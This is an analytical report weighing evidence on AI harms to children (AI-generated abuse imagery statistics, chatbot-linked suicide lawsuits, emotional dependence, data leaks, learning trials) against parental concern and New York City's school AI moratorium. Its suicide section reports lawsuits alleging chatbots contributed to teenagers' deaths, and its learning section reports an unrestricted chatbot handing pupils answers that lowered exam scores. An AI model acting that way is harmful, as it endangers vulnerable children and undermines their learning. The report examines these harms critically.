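| CSAM found in AI training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file and typing a prompt | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, without a typed prompt | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell how anyone used it | 200,000+ |

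The last row accounts for about half of the total. In March 2026 NCMEC put it at 133,000, which left the rows about 70,000 short of the roughly 400,000 reports that hadn't come from Amazon. The later figure closes that gap only by adding more reports that nobody can interpret.

NCMEC also says that 182,000 reports involved people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made CSAM. This is the sum of the second, third and fourth rows, and most of it is the 145,000. The description of that row is vague and could cover a user who uploaded an existing abuse image to an AI tool and got no new image back.

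These numbers should not be divided by the number of American children, because only 9% of all CyberTipline reports in 2025 concerned users in the United States, while 77% concerned users elsewhere and the rest had no known origin. A better measure is the AI-linked share of all reports, which was about 2% excluding Amazon's reports.

Only one of NCMEC's figures counts children. It knows of more than 275 identified direct victims of AI-made CSAM, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. NCMEC gives the period as 2024 and 2025 on its web page, but as since 2023 in its annual report. The figure is a minimum because it includes a child only if someone found the image, reported it and identified the child.

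Companies are also poor at recognising AI-made material, or at least at labelling it. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies flagged about 11,000. The true number of AI-generated files could be higher, since staff may mistake the most realistic fakes for photographs.

### How the early figures misled people

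In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the CyberTipline had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the reports, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. A day later the newspaper added a correction saying that the reports covered both finished material and attempts to create it. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the correction was still wrong, because most of the reports were about neither.

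NCMEC didn't clear up the confusion. Its September announcement, *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call*, reported that the half-year total had risen from 6,835 to 440,419 but gave no breakdown. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed NCMEC's staff about AI-made CSAM, blames the reporting form, which had a single "Generative AI" checkbox that companies ticked for quite different reasons. Meanwhile, a press release for a Senate bill cited the newspaper's story as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

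In *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*, a January 2026 Bloomberg story carried by The Star, Amazon says that none of the material it reported was AI-generated. The company had used hashing, which turns each file into a short code, to look for matches between training data and a database of known abuse images of real victims. Amazon deliberately accepted loose matches, so the system also flagged innocent pictures.

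In April, Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley that human reviewers had confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 files as CSAM. The other 99.6% were false alarms, and Amazon withdrew them. Nearly three-quarters of the 1.5 million "AI-related" reports for 2025 therefore concerned no abuse material, real or generated. Amazon's transparency report gives the same figures, and by August 2026 NCMEC's web page listed the 2025 total as "more than 400,000".

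Even without Amazon, the 2025 total of AI-related reports to NCMEC was about six times the entire 2024 total, so some of the people who corrected the story overcorrected. Pfefferkorn concluded in January that there had never been a massive increase in AI-made CSAM, partly because an NCMEC official had told Bloomberg that other companies' AI-related reports came in "really, really small volumes". NCMEC's breakdown, published two months later, makes that conclusion hard to defend.

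The underlying growth may have been faster than that. Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and if all of them were among that year's 67,000, reports from everyone else rose from about 36,000 to about 400,000. Some of that increase would reflect more abuse, and some would reflect more companies offering image tools and checking what users upload to them, but the reports don't show how much each contributed.

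### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse material and gets it removed, uses a clearer unit, because its analysts check each image against the legal definition. In 2025 they found 4,586 realistic AI-generated images, 1% of all the abuse images they dealt with, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that they found 6,310 in those six months. That is 40% more than in all of 2025, based on the slightly lower 2025 total of 4,512 in Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

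Videos increased far more. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* reports 3,440 AI videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, a rise of 26,362%. The percentage means little because the 2024 count was so small, but 3,440 videos are plainly a new problem. Analysts placed 65% of the videos in the most severe legal category. Among still images, 23% of the AI-generated ones were in that category, compared with 15% of the others.

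The IWF's figures are counts of images, not children. The IWF warns that one child may appear in many images, since creators sometimes generate large sets of the same child, and that some images may show nobody real. The total also depends on how much analysts search and where they look, so it doesn't measure how much material exists.

Report Remove, a helpline that the IWF runs with the charity Childline, comes closer to counting victims, because British under-18s use it to report sexual images of themselves. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives 420 reports involving suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, against 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed 268 of the 420 as illegal. But the child decides whether to describe an image as faked, and the category includes ordinary photo editing. The service also misses any child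 who has never heard of it or doesn't know the image exists.

### Surveys of children about fake nude images

Surveys can find victims who never reported anything. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by the American child-safety nonprofit Thorn, found that 6% of American teenagers said someone had made a deepfake nude of them and 10% knew someone it had happened to. Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in September and October, according to Education Week (2025). UNICEF estimates that at least 1.2 million children aged 12 to 17 across 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year, including 1 child in 25 in some of those countries.

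*Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) reports a much higher rate. Of 557 American teenagers, 36.3% said someone had created a sexualized AI image of them without their consent, and 55.3% said they had used "nudify" software.

There are good reasons to doubt Steel's figures. The teenagers came from an opt-in panel, and only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form agreed, after reading the questions. Of the 936 young people who went on to the survey, Steel excluded 264 who gave an age outside 13 to 17, although their parents had put them forward as being in that range. If more than a quarter were the wrong age or weren't paying attention, some who passed the check were probably unreliable too. Teenagers who answered with a parent present also reported as much as those who answered alone, which is strange.

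Other surveys give different figures partly because they measure different things. *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* cites a survey in which 13% of British teenagers had "experienced" nude deepfakes, which could include having seen one. It also cites a Spanish study in which one in five young people said that someone had used AI to make naked images of them before they were 18.

UNICEF's figure is the most trustworthy of these because interviewers questioned nationally representative samples of households. Thorn's 6% is plausible, but a small share of joke answers could account for much of it, as in any survey about a rare experience. Applied to the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17, 6% would mean about 1.3 million victims. Even if three-quarters of the yes answers were false, more than 300,000 teenagers would be victims, over a thousand times the number NCMEC has identified.

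AI's role in an AI-generated image is clear, but the harm to a child is harder to measure. NCMEC describes harassment, bullying and blackmail, including cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture and the offender generated one instead. It also knows of at least three dozen American boys who took their own lives after financial sextortion, a crime in which offenders threaten to share sexual images unless the victim pays. That total isn't limited to cases involving AI, so it shows how serious the crime can be but not how many of the deaths involved AI.

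### Suicide, self-harm and distress

The evidence that chatbots have contributed to children's deaths comes mainly from lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, and in January 2026 both companies agreed to settle with her and several other families. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

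A settlement does not establish whether a chatbot caused the harm, and a verdict would decide that for only one child. Which cases reach court depends on whether parents find the conversations and a lawyer willing to sue. No official register of deaths seems to record whether a child had been confiding in a chatbot, so there is no known total of such deaths to compare the lawsuits with.

In court, the important evidence is what the chatbot wrote. Chatbot use alone is weak evidence of harm in any one case, because so many teenagers use chatbots. In 2023, one in five American high school students told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. If 64% of teenagers use chatbots, about 13% would both use them and have seriously considered suicide, even if the two were unrelated (0.20 × 0.64).

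OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users. The estimate combines adults and teenagers, and depends on software and reviewers recognising such conversations. It also doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused harm. About 5% of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide each year, so a product with this many users would have many such conversations even if it did no harm.

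Many young people go to chatbots because they already feel bad. Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Network Open*, found that 13% of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked generative AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. A 2025 survey by the Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity, found that about a quarter of 13- to 17-year-olds in England and Wales had used a chatbot for mental health support in the past year. Among those affected by serious violence, the share was nearer 40%.

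This makes simple comparisons between users and non-users almost useless. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 teenagers are distressed, and that 40% of the distressed ones and 10% of the others confide in a chatbot. Then 40 of the 130 who confide are distressed (31%), compared with 60 of the 870 who don't (7%). A survey would find that teenagers who confide in chatbots are more than four times as likely to be distressed, even though the chatbots in this example had no effect. The comparison could look bad even if they had helped. Common Sense Media's finding that daily AI users were lonelier than occasional users has the same problem.

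Studies that follow the same children over time give better evidence. Shunsen Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. Those with more mental health problems in the first survey tended to be more dependent on AI in the second, but dependence in the first did not predict worse mental health later. This supports the idea that distress leads to heavy use more than the reverse. However, the adolescents used many kinds of AI, and a study of this size could easily miss a severe effect on a handful of them.

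National trends don't suggest that chatbots have had a large effect on teenagers as a whole. According to the US government's annual survey on drug use and health, the share of 12- to 17-year-olds with serious thoughts of suicide fell from 12.9% in 2021 to 10.1% in 2024, while chatbots were spreading. It might have fallen further without them. A few dozen deaths a year would be too few to show up in these figures.

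There is some evidence of benefit too. Of the young people in McBain's survey who had asked for advice, 93% found it at least somewhat helpful, though that doesn't show they got better. A 2025 trial at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults to either use a purpose-built therapy chatbot called Therabot or join a waiting list. Among Therabot users with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average, considerably more than among people on the waiting list. Staff watched the conversations for danger, and all the participants were adults, so the trial is a poor guide to what happens when a 13-year-old confides in an ordinary chatbot without supervision.

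### Emotional dependence

There is no agreed threshold for how much attachment to a chatbot counts as dependence. Researchers usually add up the answers to a questionnaire and choose a cut-off, which determines how many children count as dependent. In Huang's study, 17% of the adolescents met the cut-off in the first survey and 24% in the second. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The gap between 24% and 0.15% comes largely from the different definitions used.

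The largest experiment on the subject involved adults. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT, and to different kinds of conversation, for four weeks. The versions made fairly little difference. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent. Participants chose for themselves how long to talk, so this finding is a correlation, although journalists often cite it as an experimental result.

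AI companions may help in the short term. In a series of studies, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one made adults feel less lonely, about as much as talking to another person did. A lonely child may feel better after each conversation and still make fewer friends over a year, but no experiment seems to have followed children for long enough to test this.

### Misuse of children's data

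Regulators count companies' violations but rarely say how many children were harmed. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims by the US Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely, undermined parents' requests to delete data and used recordings to improve its algorithms. Italy's privacy regulator fined Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, €5 million in 2025, partly because the app had no effective way to keep children out.

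Leaks show how much a toy can collect. In January 2026 *Wired* reported that two security researchers had opened about 50,000 logs of children's conversations with Bondu toys by signing in to the company's website with a Google account. Bondu fixed the flaw within hours and said it had found no sign that anyone else had got in. If that is right, the leak caused no known harm to any child.

Even when a child's privacy has clearly been violated, it is uncertain how much AI contributed. A hacker took data on more than six million children from the toy maker VTech in 2015, long before toys used generative AI. Talking toys probably make such breaches worse, because children tell a toy friend more than they would type into a registration form. But any resulting harm, such as identity theft or embarrassment, may come years later, when nobody is likely to trace it to a toy.

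### Learning

The evidence on causation is strongest for learning, because researchers can randomly assign pupils to use AI. The warning that Bursztyn and colleagues showed to parents came from an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). It involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised with or without AI, and everyone then took an exam without help.

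Some classes practised with GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, the same model with safeguards. Teachers wrote hints and listed common mistakes for each problem, and the researchers instructed GPT Tutor to guide pupils without giving away the answer. The remaining classes had only their books and notes.

| Compared with pupils who had no AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
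|---|---|---|
| Score while practising | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Score in the exam without AI | 17% lower | No clear difference |

Pupils with GPT Base often just asked for the answer. This harmed their learning, but they thought they had learned no less than the others. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask teenagers whether AI harms their learning, including the one in which 39% of those using AI for schoolwork felt they were missing out.

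A parent who read only the warning would not have learned that GPT Tutor's safeguards removed most of the loss, though they produced no gain in the exam. The experiment also supports a narrower claim than "AI weakens learning". Pupils took the exam straight after practising, so the results can't show whether they lose skills over several years. GPT-4 also got about half of the problems wrong, and today's models would get far fewer wrong. Better answers could teach pupils more, or make copying more tempting.

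Newer trials have found gains, all with AI in a structured role:

- In Nigeria, a World Bank team led by Martín De Simone randomly assigned secondary pupils to six weeks of after-school English lessons with Microsoft's chatbot and a teacher. Their scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching.
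- In five British secondary schools, Google and the education company Eedi had human tutors check every message from an AI maths tutor before pupils saw it. The tutors approved 76% with little or no change. Pupils then solved the first problem on the next topic 66% of the time, against 61% after help from a human tutor alone. With only 165 pupils, the difference could be partly chance.
- In the United States, Stanford researchers gave some human tutors an AI assistant that suggested what to say. Their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and 9 points more likely if the tutor had a low rating to begin with.

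None of these trials measured unsupervised use of a general chatbot for homework, which is what most children do. The Turkish result for GPT Base comes closest. No trial can show how many pupils copy answers instead of asking for explanations. National test results can't either, since American 13-year-olds' scores in reading and maths were already falling between 2012 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

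### How good is the evidence for each harm?

The ratings below measure how good the evidence is, not how bad the harm is. A weak rating for size means that nobody has properly counted the children affected, so the number could be very large or very small.

| Harm | Size: how many children? | Severity: how badly? | Causation: is AI responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual exploitation with AI-made images | Moderate. Reports and images are increasing, but estimates of victims range from hundreds identified to over a million in surveys | Moderate. Serious harm in known cases, little measurement of typical ones | Strong for images that AI made, weak for many CyberTipline reports |
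| Self-harm and other mental-health harm | Weak. Lawsuits, and company estimates that don't separate children | Strong for deaths, weak for milder distress | Weak. Distressed teenagers seek out chatbots |
| Emotional dependence | Weak. The answer depends on the definition | Weak. Little long-term research on children | Weak. The main experiment did not randomise time spent |
| Weaker learning | Weak. Many pupils use AI, but nobody knows how many use it in harmful ways | Moderate. A 17% loss in one exam, unknown over years | Strong for an unrestricted chatbot in one experiment; structured tools have shown no loss or a gain |
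| Misuse of children's data | Weak. Regulators count violations and leaks, not injuries | Weak. Few known injuries | Moderate. Clear violations, but similar ones happened without generative AI |

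## Does parents' concern match the harm data?

Parents seem to worry too little about chatbots weakening their children's learning, and they probably overestimate how many young people have an AI friend. For the other harms, researchers have measured either the concern or the harm too poorly to tell whether the two match. The comparison is also difficult because a percentage of worried parents and a count of harmed children are different kinds of measure, so the answer depends on what counts as a match.

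### What a match would look like

Parents' concern could match harm in ranking, meaning the harms that worry the most parents also do the most damage. Testing this requires a poll that asks the same parents about every harm, and a count of each harm in one unit, such as deaths or children affected. For AI, no survey covers all five groups of harm, and no common count exists, since charities count images while economists measure test scores.

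Parents' concern could also rise or fall over time as harm does. Checking that would require polls that repeat the same question for years and yearly counts of harm that use the same definition. Polls about AI and children are recent, and their wording keeps changing. The best-known yearly count, NCMEC's, included more than a million reports for 2025 that Amazon later withdrew.

Finally, concern could be greater in families whose children face more risk. To test this, researchers would need to match each parent's answers with their own child's experience, and have enough harmed children to compare with the rest. Pew's survey of parents and their teenagers comes closest, but Pew published only separate totals for the two groups. The sample is also too small to study rare harms. If a harm affected 1 in 200 teenagers, only about 7 of Pew's 1,458 parent-teenager pairs would include a victim.

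None of these tests shows how much parents should worry, because parents could rank every harm correctly and still be twice as worried as they should be.

### Guns, obesity and other well-counted problems

The method is easier to judge on subjects with better data. In February 2025, C.S. Mott Children's Hospital at the University of Michigan surveyed 2,021 American parents for its national poll on children's health, using KnowledgePanel, the probability panel that Pew used. In the Mott Poll's *Top health concerns for 2025* (2025), 75% called social media a big problem for American children and teenagers, and 51% said the same of guns. But in 2024, guns were the leading cause of death among 1- to 17-year-olds for the fifth year in a row, according to a Johns Hopkins analysis reported by Stateline (2026).

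Official counts exist for five of the poll's topics.

| Topic | "Big problem" (%) | Deaths in a year | Children affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 62 | 1,478 suicides | 3.8 million with major depression |
| Obesity | 56 | Very few | About 15.6 million |
| Guns | 51 | 2,214 | Thousands shot |
| Drinking and drugs | 47 | 441 overdoses | 2 million with a substance use disorder |
| Child abuse and neglect | 42 | 1,773 | 532,228 confirmed victims |

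*5 Key Facts on Adolescent Mental Health and Substance Use Disorders* (Panchal, 2026), published by the health research organisation KFF, gives the 2024 figures for suicide, depression and substance use among adolescents. *How Schools Have Responded to the Youth Fentanyl Crisis* (Panchal, 2025) gives the overdose deaths. *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024* (Finkelhor, Saito and Jones, 2026) gives the number of abuse victims, and the Child Welfare League of America (CWLA, 2026) gives the number of deaths from abuse. The obesity figure is the 21.1% rate in *NCHS Releases Updates to Obesity Estimates* (Tsai, 2026) multiplied by the number of Americans aged 2 to 19, roughly 74 million. Obesity ranks last on deaths because doctors seldom record it as the cause of a child's death.

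Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It runs from −1, when one ordering is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical. For *n* topics without ties, with *d* the difference between a topic's two ranks, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

| Topic | Rank by concern | Rank by deaths | d² | Rank by children affected | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
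| Obesity | 2 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Guns | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Drinking and drugs | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Child abuse and neglect | 5 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | | | 26 | | 8 |

When harms are ranked by deaths, ρ = 1 − (6 × 26) ÷ (5 × 24) = −0.30, so parents' order looks slightly backwards. When the same parents' answers are compared with harms ranked by the number of children affected, ρ = 1 − (6 × 8) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.60, which looks like a fairly good match.

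Neither correlation is reliable. Five topics can be ranked in 120 ways, and 21 of those match the ranking by number of children affected at least as well as the parents' ranking does. Small choices about how to count deaths also affect the result. More than 4 in 10 adolescent suicides over the past decade involved a firearm, so the table counts roughly 600 deaths as both suicides and gun deaths. Counting them only as suicides puts guns below child abuse and lowers the correlation for deaths to −0.50.

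The results also depend on which topics are compared. This comparison leaves out social media, screen time and internet safety, the poll's top three topics and the closest to AI, because the available figures measure use rather than harm. Motor vehicle crashes were the leading cause of accidental death among Americans aged 10 to 19 in 2024, according to NCHS's *Leading Mechanisms of Unintentional Injury Death Among Youth Ages 10–19 Years* (2026), but they aren't among the poll's 24 topics. A comparison based on a poll can't show whether parents worry too little about hazards the poll leaves out.

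### "Big problem" is not a guess at deaths

The Mott Poll asked parents what they considered big problems, not how many children die, so their answers can reflect other kinds of harm. A parent who calls mental health a big problem may be thinking of a daughter who missed a term of school, and 56% of parents called the cost of healthcare a big problem. Parents could choose as many problems as they liked, and 63% chose ten or more. The percentages show how many parents considered something a big problem, not how serious they thought it was. The 51% who chose guns may include many who think guns are the worst problem in the country.

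Parents' answers also vary for reasons unrelated to children's risk. In all, 72% of mothers and 50% of fathers called mental health a big problem, and 58% of mothers and 37% of fathers said the same of child abduction and sex trafficking. As groups, mothers and fathers have mostly the same children, so differences in the children's risk can't explain gaps of more than 20 points.

Overall, 48% of parents called abduction and trafficking a big problem, and 42% said the same of abuse and neglect. CWLA reports 1,532 child victims of sex trafficking in 2024, against more than half a million confirmed victims of abuse and neglect. The trafficking figure leaves out abductions and victims no agency found, and parents may reasonably think trafficking far worse than most neglect. But 76% of the people who maltreated children were the victims' parents, and parents may find it easier to imagine a stranger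 as the danger. If the same is true of AI, parents may picture a distant criminal making fake nude images, although NCMEC found that the offender was often someone in the child's life.

### Does concern follow harm over time?

Parents' concern about smoking and vaping rose between 2023 and 2025, while students' tobacco use fell. In the Mott Poll, the share of parents calling smoking and vaping a big problem rose from 48% in 2023 to 56% in 2025. The number of students using tobacco products fell from 2.80 million in 2023 to 2.25 million in 2024, according to *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students*, and to about 2 million in 2025, according to the FDA's *Results from the Annual National Youth Tobacco Survey (NYTS)*.

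The pattern is similar for drugs. Adolescent overdose deaths fell from 721 in 2022 to 441 in 2024, yet concern about drinking and drugs rose slightly, from 44% in 2023 (Mostafavi, *Overuse of social media and devices top parent concerns*) to 47%. But parents seem to have become more worried about most things. Of the 20 topics that appear in both polls under much the same name, concern rose for 16, and the typical change was about four points, so perhaps half of the rise in concern about smoking and vaping was part of this general increase.

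Whether parents are wrong about a trend can depend on the starting year. In 2025, 83% of parents thought children's mental health was getting worse. Panchal (2026) reports that the share of adolescents with major depression fell from 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, and that suicides had declined since 2018. But parents comparing 2023 with a decade earlier would have been right, since 40% of high school students reported feeling sad and hopeless in 2023, up from 30% in 2013.

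Official trends can mislead too. Finkelhor and colleagues report that confirmed sexual abuse has fallen by 70% since 1993, but total reports to child protection agencies have increased. Child Welfare Monitor (2026), a blog, argues that the recent declines can't be treated as real trends because changes in state policy and practice influence the counts too heavily. Counts of AI harm are much newer and have the same weakness, since an increase may mean only that more companies have started looking for harm.

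Repeating the Mott list with AI on it would at least start a record of how parents' concern changes over time. As of late November 2026, the Mott Poll's *Infographics* page showed no polls on AI and no new list of top concerns. The nearest substitute is a question in the National Parents Union's *National Parent Poll* (2026) about effects on parents' own children. AI's net score was +4, between the internet (+10) and phones (−3) and far above social media. AI's harms may be less visible to parents, or smaller so far.

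### Do families at more risk worry more?

Parents' concern appears to match the harm data for some older hazards. In the 2023 Mott Poll, parents in low-income households were more likely than others to see unsafe neighbourhoods, school violence, drugs and child abuse as big problems. Susan Woolford, a paediatrician and the poll's co-director, suggested that such differences may reflect their daily experience. Better-off parents were more likely to worry about devices and social media.

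With AI, the limited evidence suggests the opposite. In Pew's survey, lower-income and Black parents were more comfortable than others with chatbots giving emotional support, although their teenagers relied on chatbots more in some ways. But these figures measure exposure, not harm, and parents' comfort may be one reason their children use chatbots freely.

### The five groups of AI harm

Parents' concern falls short of the evidence most clearly on weaker learning. Before reading any warning, parents in Bursztyn and colleagues' main experiment guessed on average that AI had raised students' later test scores, when the Turkish trial had found that it lowered them. Most children also use unrestricted chatbots for homework. Yet respondents to the Count on Mothers survey worried less about learning than about unsafe content.

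Parents' worry about cheating, which overlaps with worry about learning, makes up some of the shortfall. Parents may be too concerned about structured tools. In one of Bursztyn and colleagues' experiments, 39% of parents wanted to ban an AI tutoring program, though in trials so far such programs have either not harmed learning or improved it. Those trials were short, and most involved a teacher or human tutor, which a child alone at home doesn't have.

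Parents' concern about emotional dependence seems to come partly from overestimating how common AI companions are. European parents' estimate of how many teenagers use them was four times the share that teenagers reported. The number of children harmed is unknown. *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that 20% of American children who use AI, and 42% of daily users, find it hard to stay away from it. That could mean an unhealthy attachment or just a habit like checking the phone.

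Parents worry about data misuse more than the known injuries justify. Large majorities say they are concerned, while regulators have found violations but hardly any injured children. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because privacy came below cheating when Child Trends made parents choose among concerns. A parent may also object to a toy company keeping recordings of a child's bedroom conversation even if no harm follows, and the number of injuries is irrelevant to that objection.

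The evidence that AI is responsible for harm from sexual images of children is good, and among the strongest for any of the harms. The number of victims is very uncertain but probably large. No national poll seems to have asked parents how much they worry that someone will make a sexual image of their child, and the European question about impersonation was broader. It is therefore not yet clear whether parents worry too much or too little about this harm.

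The evidence is too thin to tell whether parents' concern about suicide and self-harm matches the actual harm. Surveys about AI therapy don't measure fear of suicide separately, and nobody knows how many of the 1,478 adolescents who died by suicide in the United States in 2024 had confided in a chatbot, or whether doing so made any difference to them.

### Parents, teachers and children

Teachers are the professionals whose views are easiest to compare with parents'. Morning Consult surveyed 1,019 educators and 1,029 parents for IBM. The educators were more familiar with AI (94% versus 81%) and more likely to have used it (84% versus 65%). Their top concerns were that students would depend on the technology or use it to cheat. Cheating was also the most common top concern among parents in the Child Trends survey, so the two groups seem to share at least that concern.

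This agreement is weak evidence that either group is right. Teachers see cheating every week but never see what children type to companion apps, so their list has the same gap as the parents'. Specialists would be a better check. Researchers could ask parents, child psychologists, police officers who investigate abuse images, and teenagers to rank the same list of harms, then calculate Spearman's correlation for each pair of groups.

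Comparisons of parents and children usually show that parents worry more. In the Common Sense Media survey of November 2025, the gap was 8 points on the misuse of children's data and 18 points on whether students should face consequences for using AI in assignments. These figures measure worry about single issues, so they can't show whether parents and children would rank the harms the same way.

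Children's answers can also be wrong, since the pupils in the Turkish trial who learned less with a chatbot didn't notice. But children have better information than their parents about companionship, because they know whether they talk to an AI friend and their parents often don't.

### Replies in the parents' defence

Data on harm lag behind the use of AI. The American figures on maltreatment in 2024 came out in January 2026, and those on accidental injury in July. Some damage also takes much longer to appear. Smoking kills very few people in childhood but many later in life, so it would rank near the bottom by childhood deaths. The harm from weaker learning and leaked data could also appear late. Suicides show up sooner because officials record the deaths within months, even if nobody records whether a chatbot was involved. The possibility of delayed harm could be used to defend any fear,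 so it is a more convincing argument when there is early evidence of damage, as there is for learning from the Turkish trial.

Official counts also miss what children hide, and most children who have a bad experience with a chatbot don't tell an adult. But children hide drug use and abuse by relatives too, so undercounting changes how the harms rank only if AI harms are undercounted more. AI sexual images probably are, since NCMEC has identified far fewer victims than Thorn's survey implies. Finkelhor and colleagues note that the maltreatment statistics mostly cover abuse by caregivers, so they would normally leave out a girl whose classmate fakes a nude picture of her.

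Parents' concern may itself reduce harm. If worried parents supervise their children and fewer get hurt as a result, their concern will look excessive in the data even though it helped. Schools' response to fentanyl is a possible parallel. By the 2024–25 school year, 52% of public schools taught pupils about the drug and 77% stocked naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. Panchal (2026) suggests that such measures may have contributed to the fall in deaths.

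It is unclear whether worrying about AI leads parents to supervise their children's use of it. In a survey by Lurie Children's Hospital in Chicago, three in four parents worried about children's growing use of AI, and 28% had set no rules or limits, according to MacTech (2026). Only 34% said their own children used AI, so many families without rules may have thought they had nothing to limit. These figures don't show whether worried parents were more likely to set rules. A study that followed families for a year or two could test that, as well as whether the rules prevented harm or just taught children to hide their AI use.

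Parents may also be right to give severity more weight than frequency. In the Mott example, guns rank above obesity only if one death counts for more than about 7,000 children with obesity (15.6 million ÷ 2,214). Many parents would accept that weight. But no single weight produces the parents' whole ranking, because a death has to count for about 8,000 affected children or more to put mental health above obesity, and fewer than about 7,000 to keep obesity above guns.

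A parent could reasonably answer that a depressed child and a child with obesity shouldn't count equally either. But if each condition gets its own weight, any ranking of worries can be justified. To test this defence, pollsters would have to ask parents how likely and how bad they think each harm is, the two questions Elena answered about her daughter, and then check whether the answers predict what worries them.

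## How has parental concern shaped laws and school rules?

Evidence that parents' concern shaped a rule is stronger when officials changed course after parents complained, or when a lawmaker named a family's case as the reason for a bill. Some recent rules on children and AI have that kind of history, while others only coincide with parents' views. Politicians often say they have listened to parents, and new rules often match what most parents tell pollsters, but neither proves that parents' concern produced the rule.

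### New York City

New York City, which runs the largest school system in the United States, reversed its position on AI within six months. Its March 2026 guidance set no limits by grade, according to Taitt's *No AI until high school*. On 2 September, Mayor Zohran Mamdani and schools chancellor Kamar Samuels announced a one-year moratorium on pupils' use of generative AI from 2-K, a programme for two-year-olds, through grade 8. The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the total, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city also barred companion chatbots in every grade.

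Up to 50,000 high school students can try five approved AI tools under a teacher's supervision, for at most 45 minutes a week. Every high school student takes two lessons a year on AI and its risks. The city made exceptions for students with disabilities, students learning English and those in career programmes. Teachers may still plan lessons with AI.

Parents' influence on this decision is well documented. In April, protesters took a petition with more than 2,200 signatures to City Hall and asked for a two-year moratorium, according to Bamberger's *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*. In June, 29 of the 51 City Council members asked for an immediate pause, arguing that the draft guidance ignored the main concerns of parents and education researchers, as ArcaMax reported. At the September announcement, Council Member Rita Joseph told campaigners, "You signed petitions. You filled our inboxes."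 Another member, Lincoln Restler, described dozens of complaints from parents whose children were learning to read by talking to AI programs. Both remarks are in the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026).

The parents who influenced the city were organised campaigners and may not be typical. The petition had about one signature for every 400 pupils, and Haimson, in *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, invited teachers, advocates and other residents to sign too. Neither the mayor nor the chancellor cited a poll. The president of the teachers' union, Michael Mulgrew, said parents were upset because "all they hear are these horror stories about A.I." His explanation is close to what the theory of social amplification predicts, although he also called AI very dangerous.

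The city's main reason was learning. Mamdani and Samuels argued that young children need teachers and have to struggle with hard problems themselves. Mamdani also said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. The city relied on this lack of evidence of benefit and cited no measurement of harm. The best evidence of harm to learning comes from the Turkish trial of an unrestricted chatbot, but that trial involved high school pupils, whom New York now allows to use AI. The approved tools are closer to the structured programs that did no harm in trials, so the high school rules fit the research fairly well, while the ban for younger children is based more on caution.

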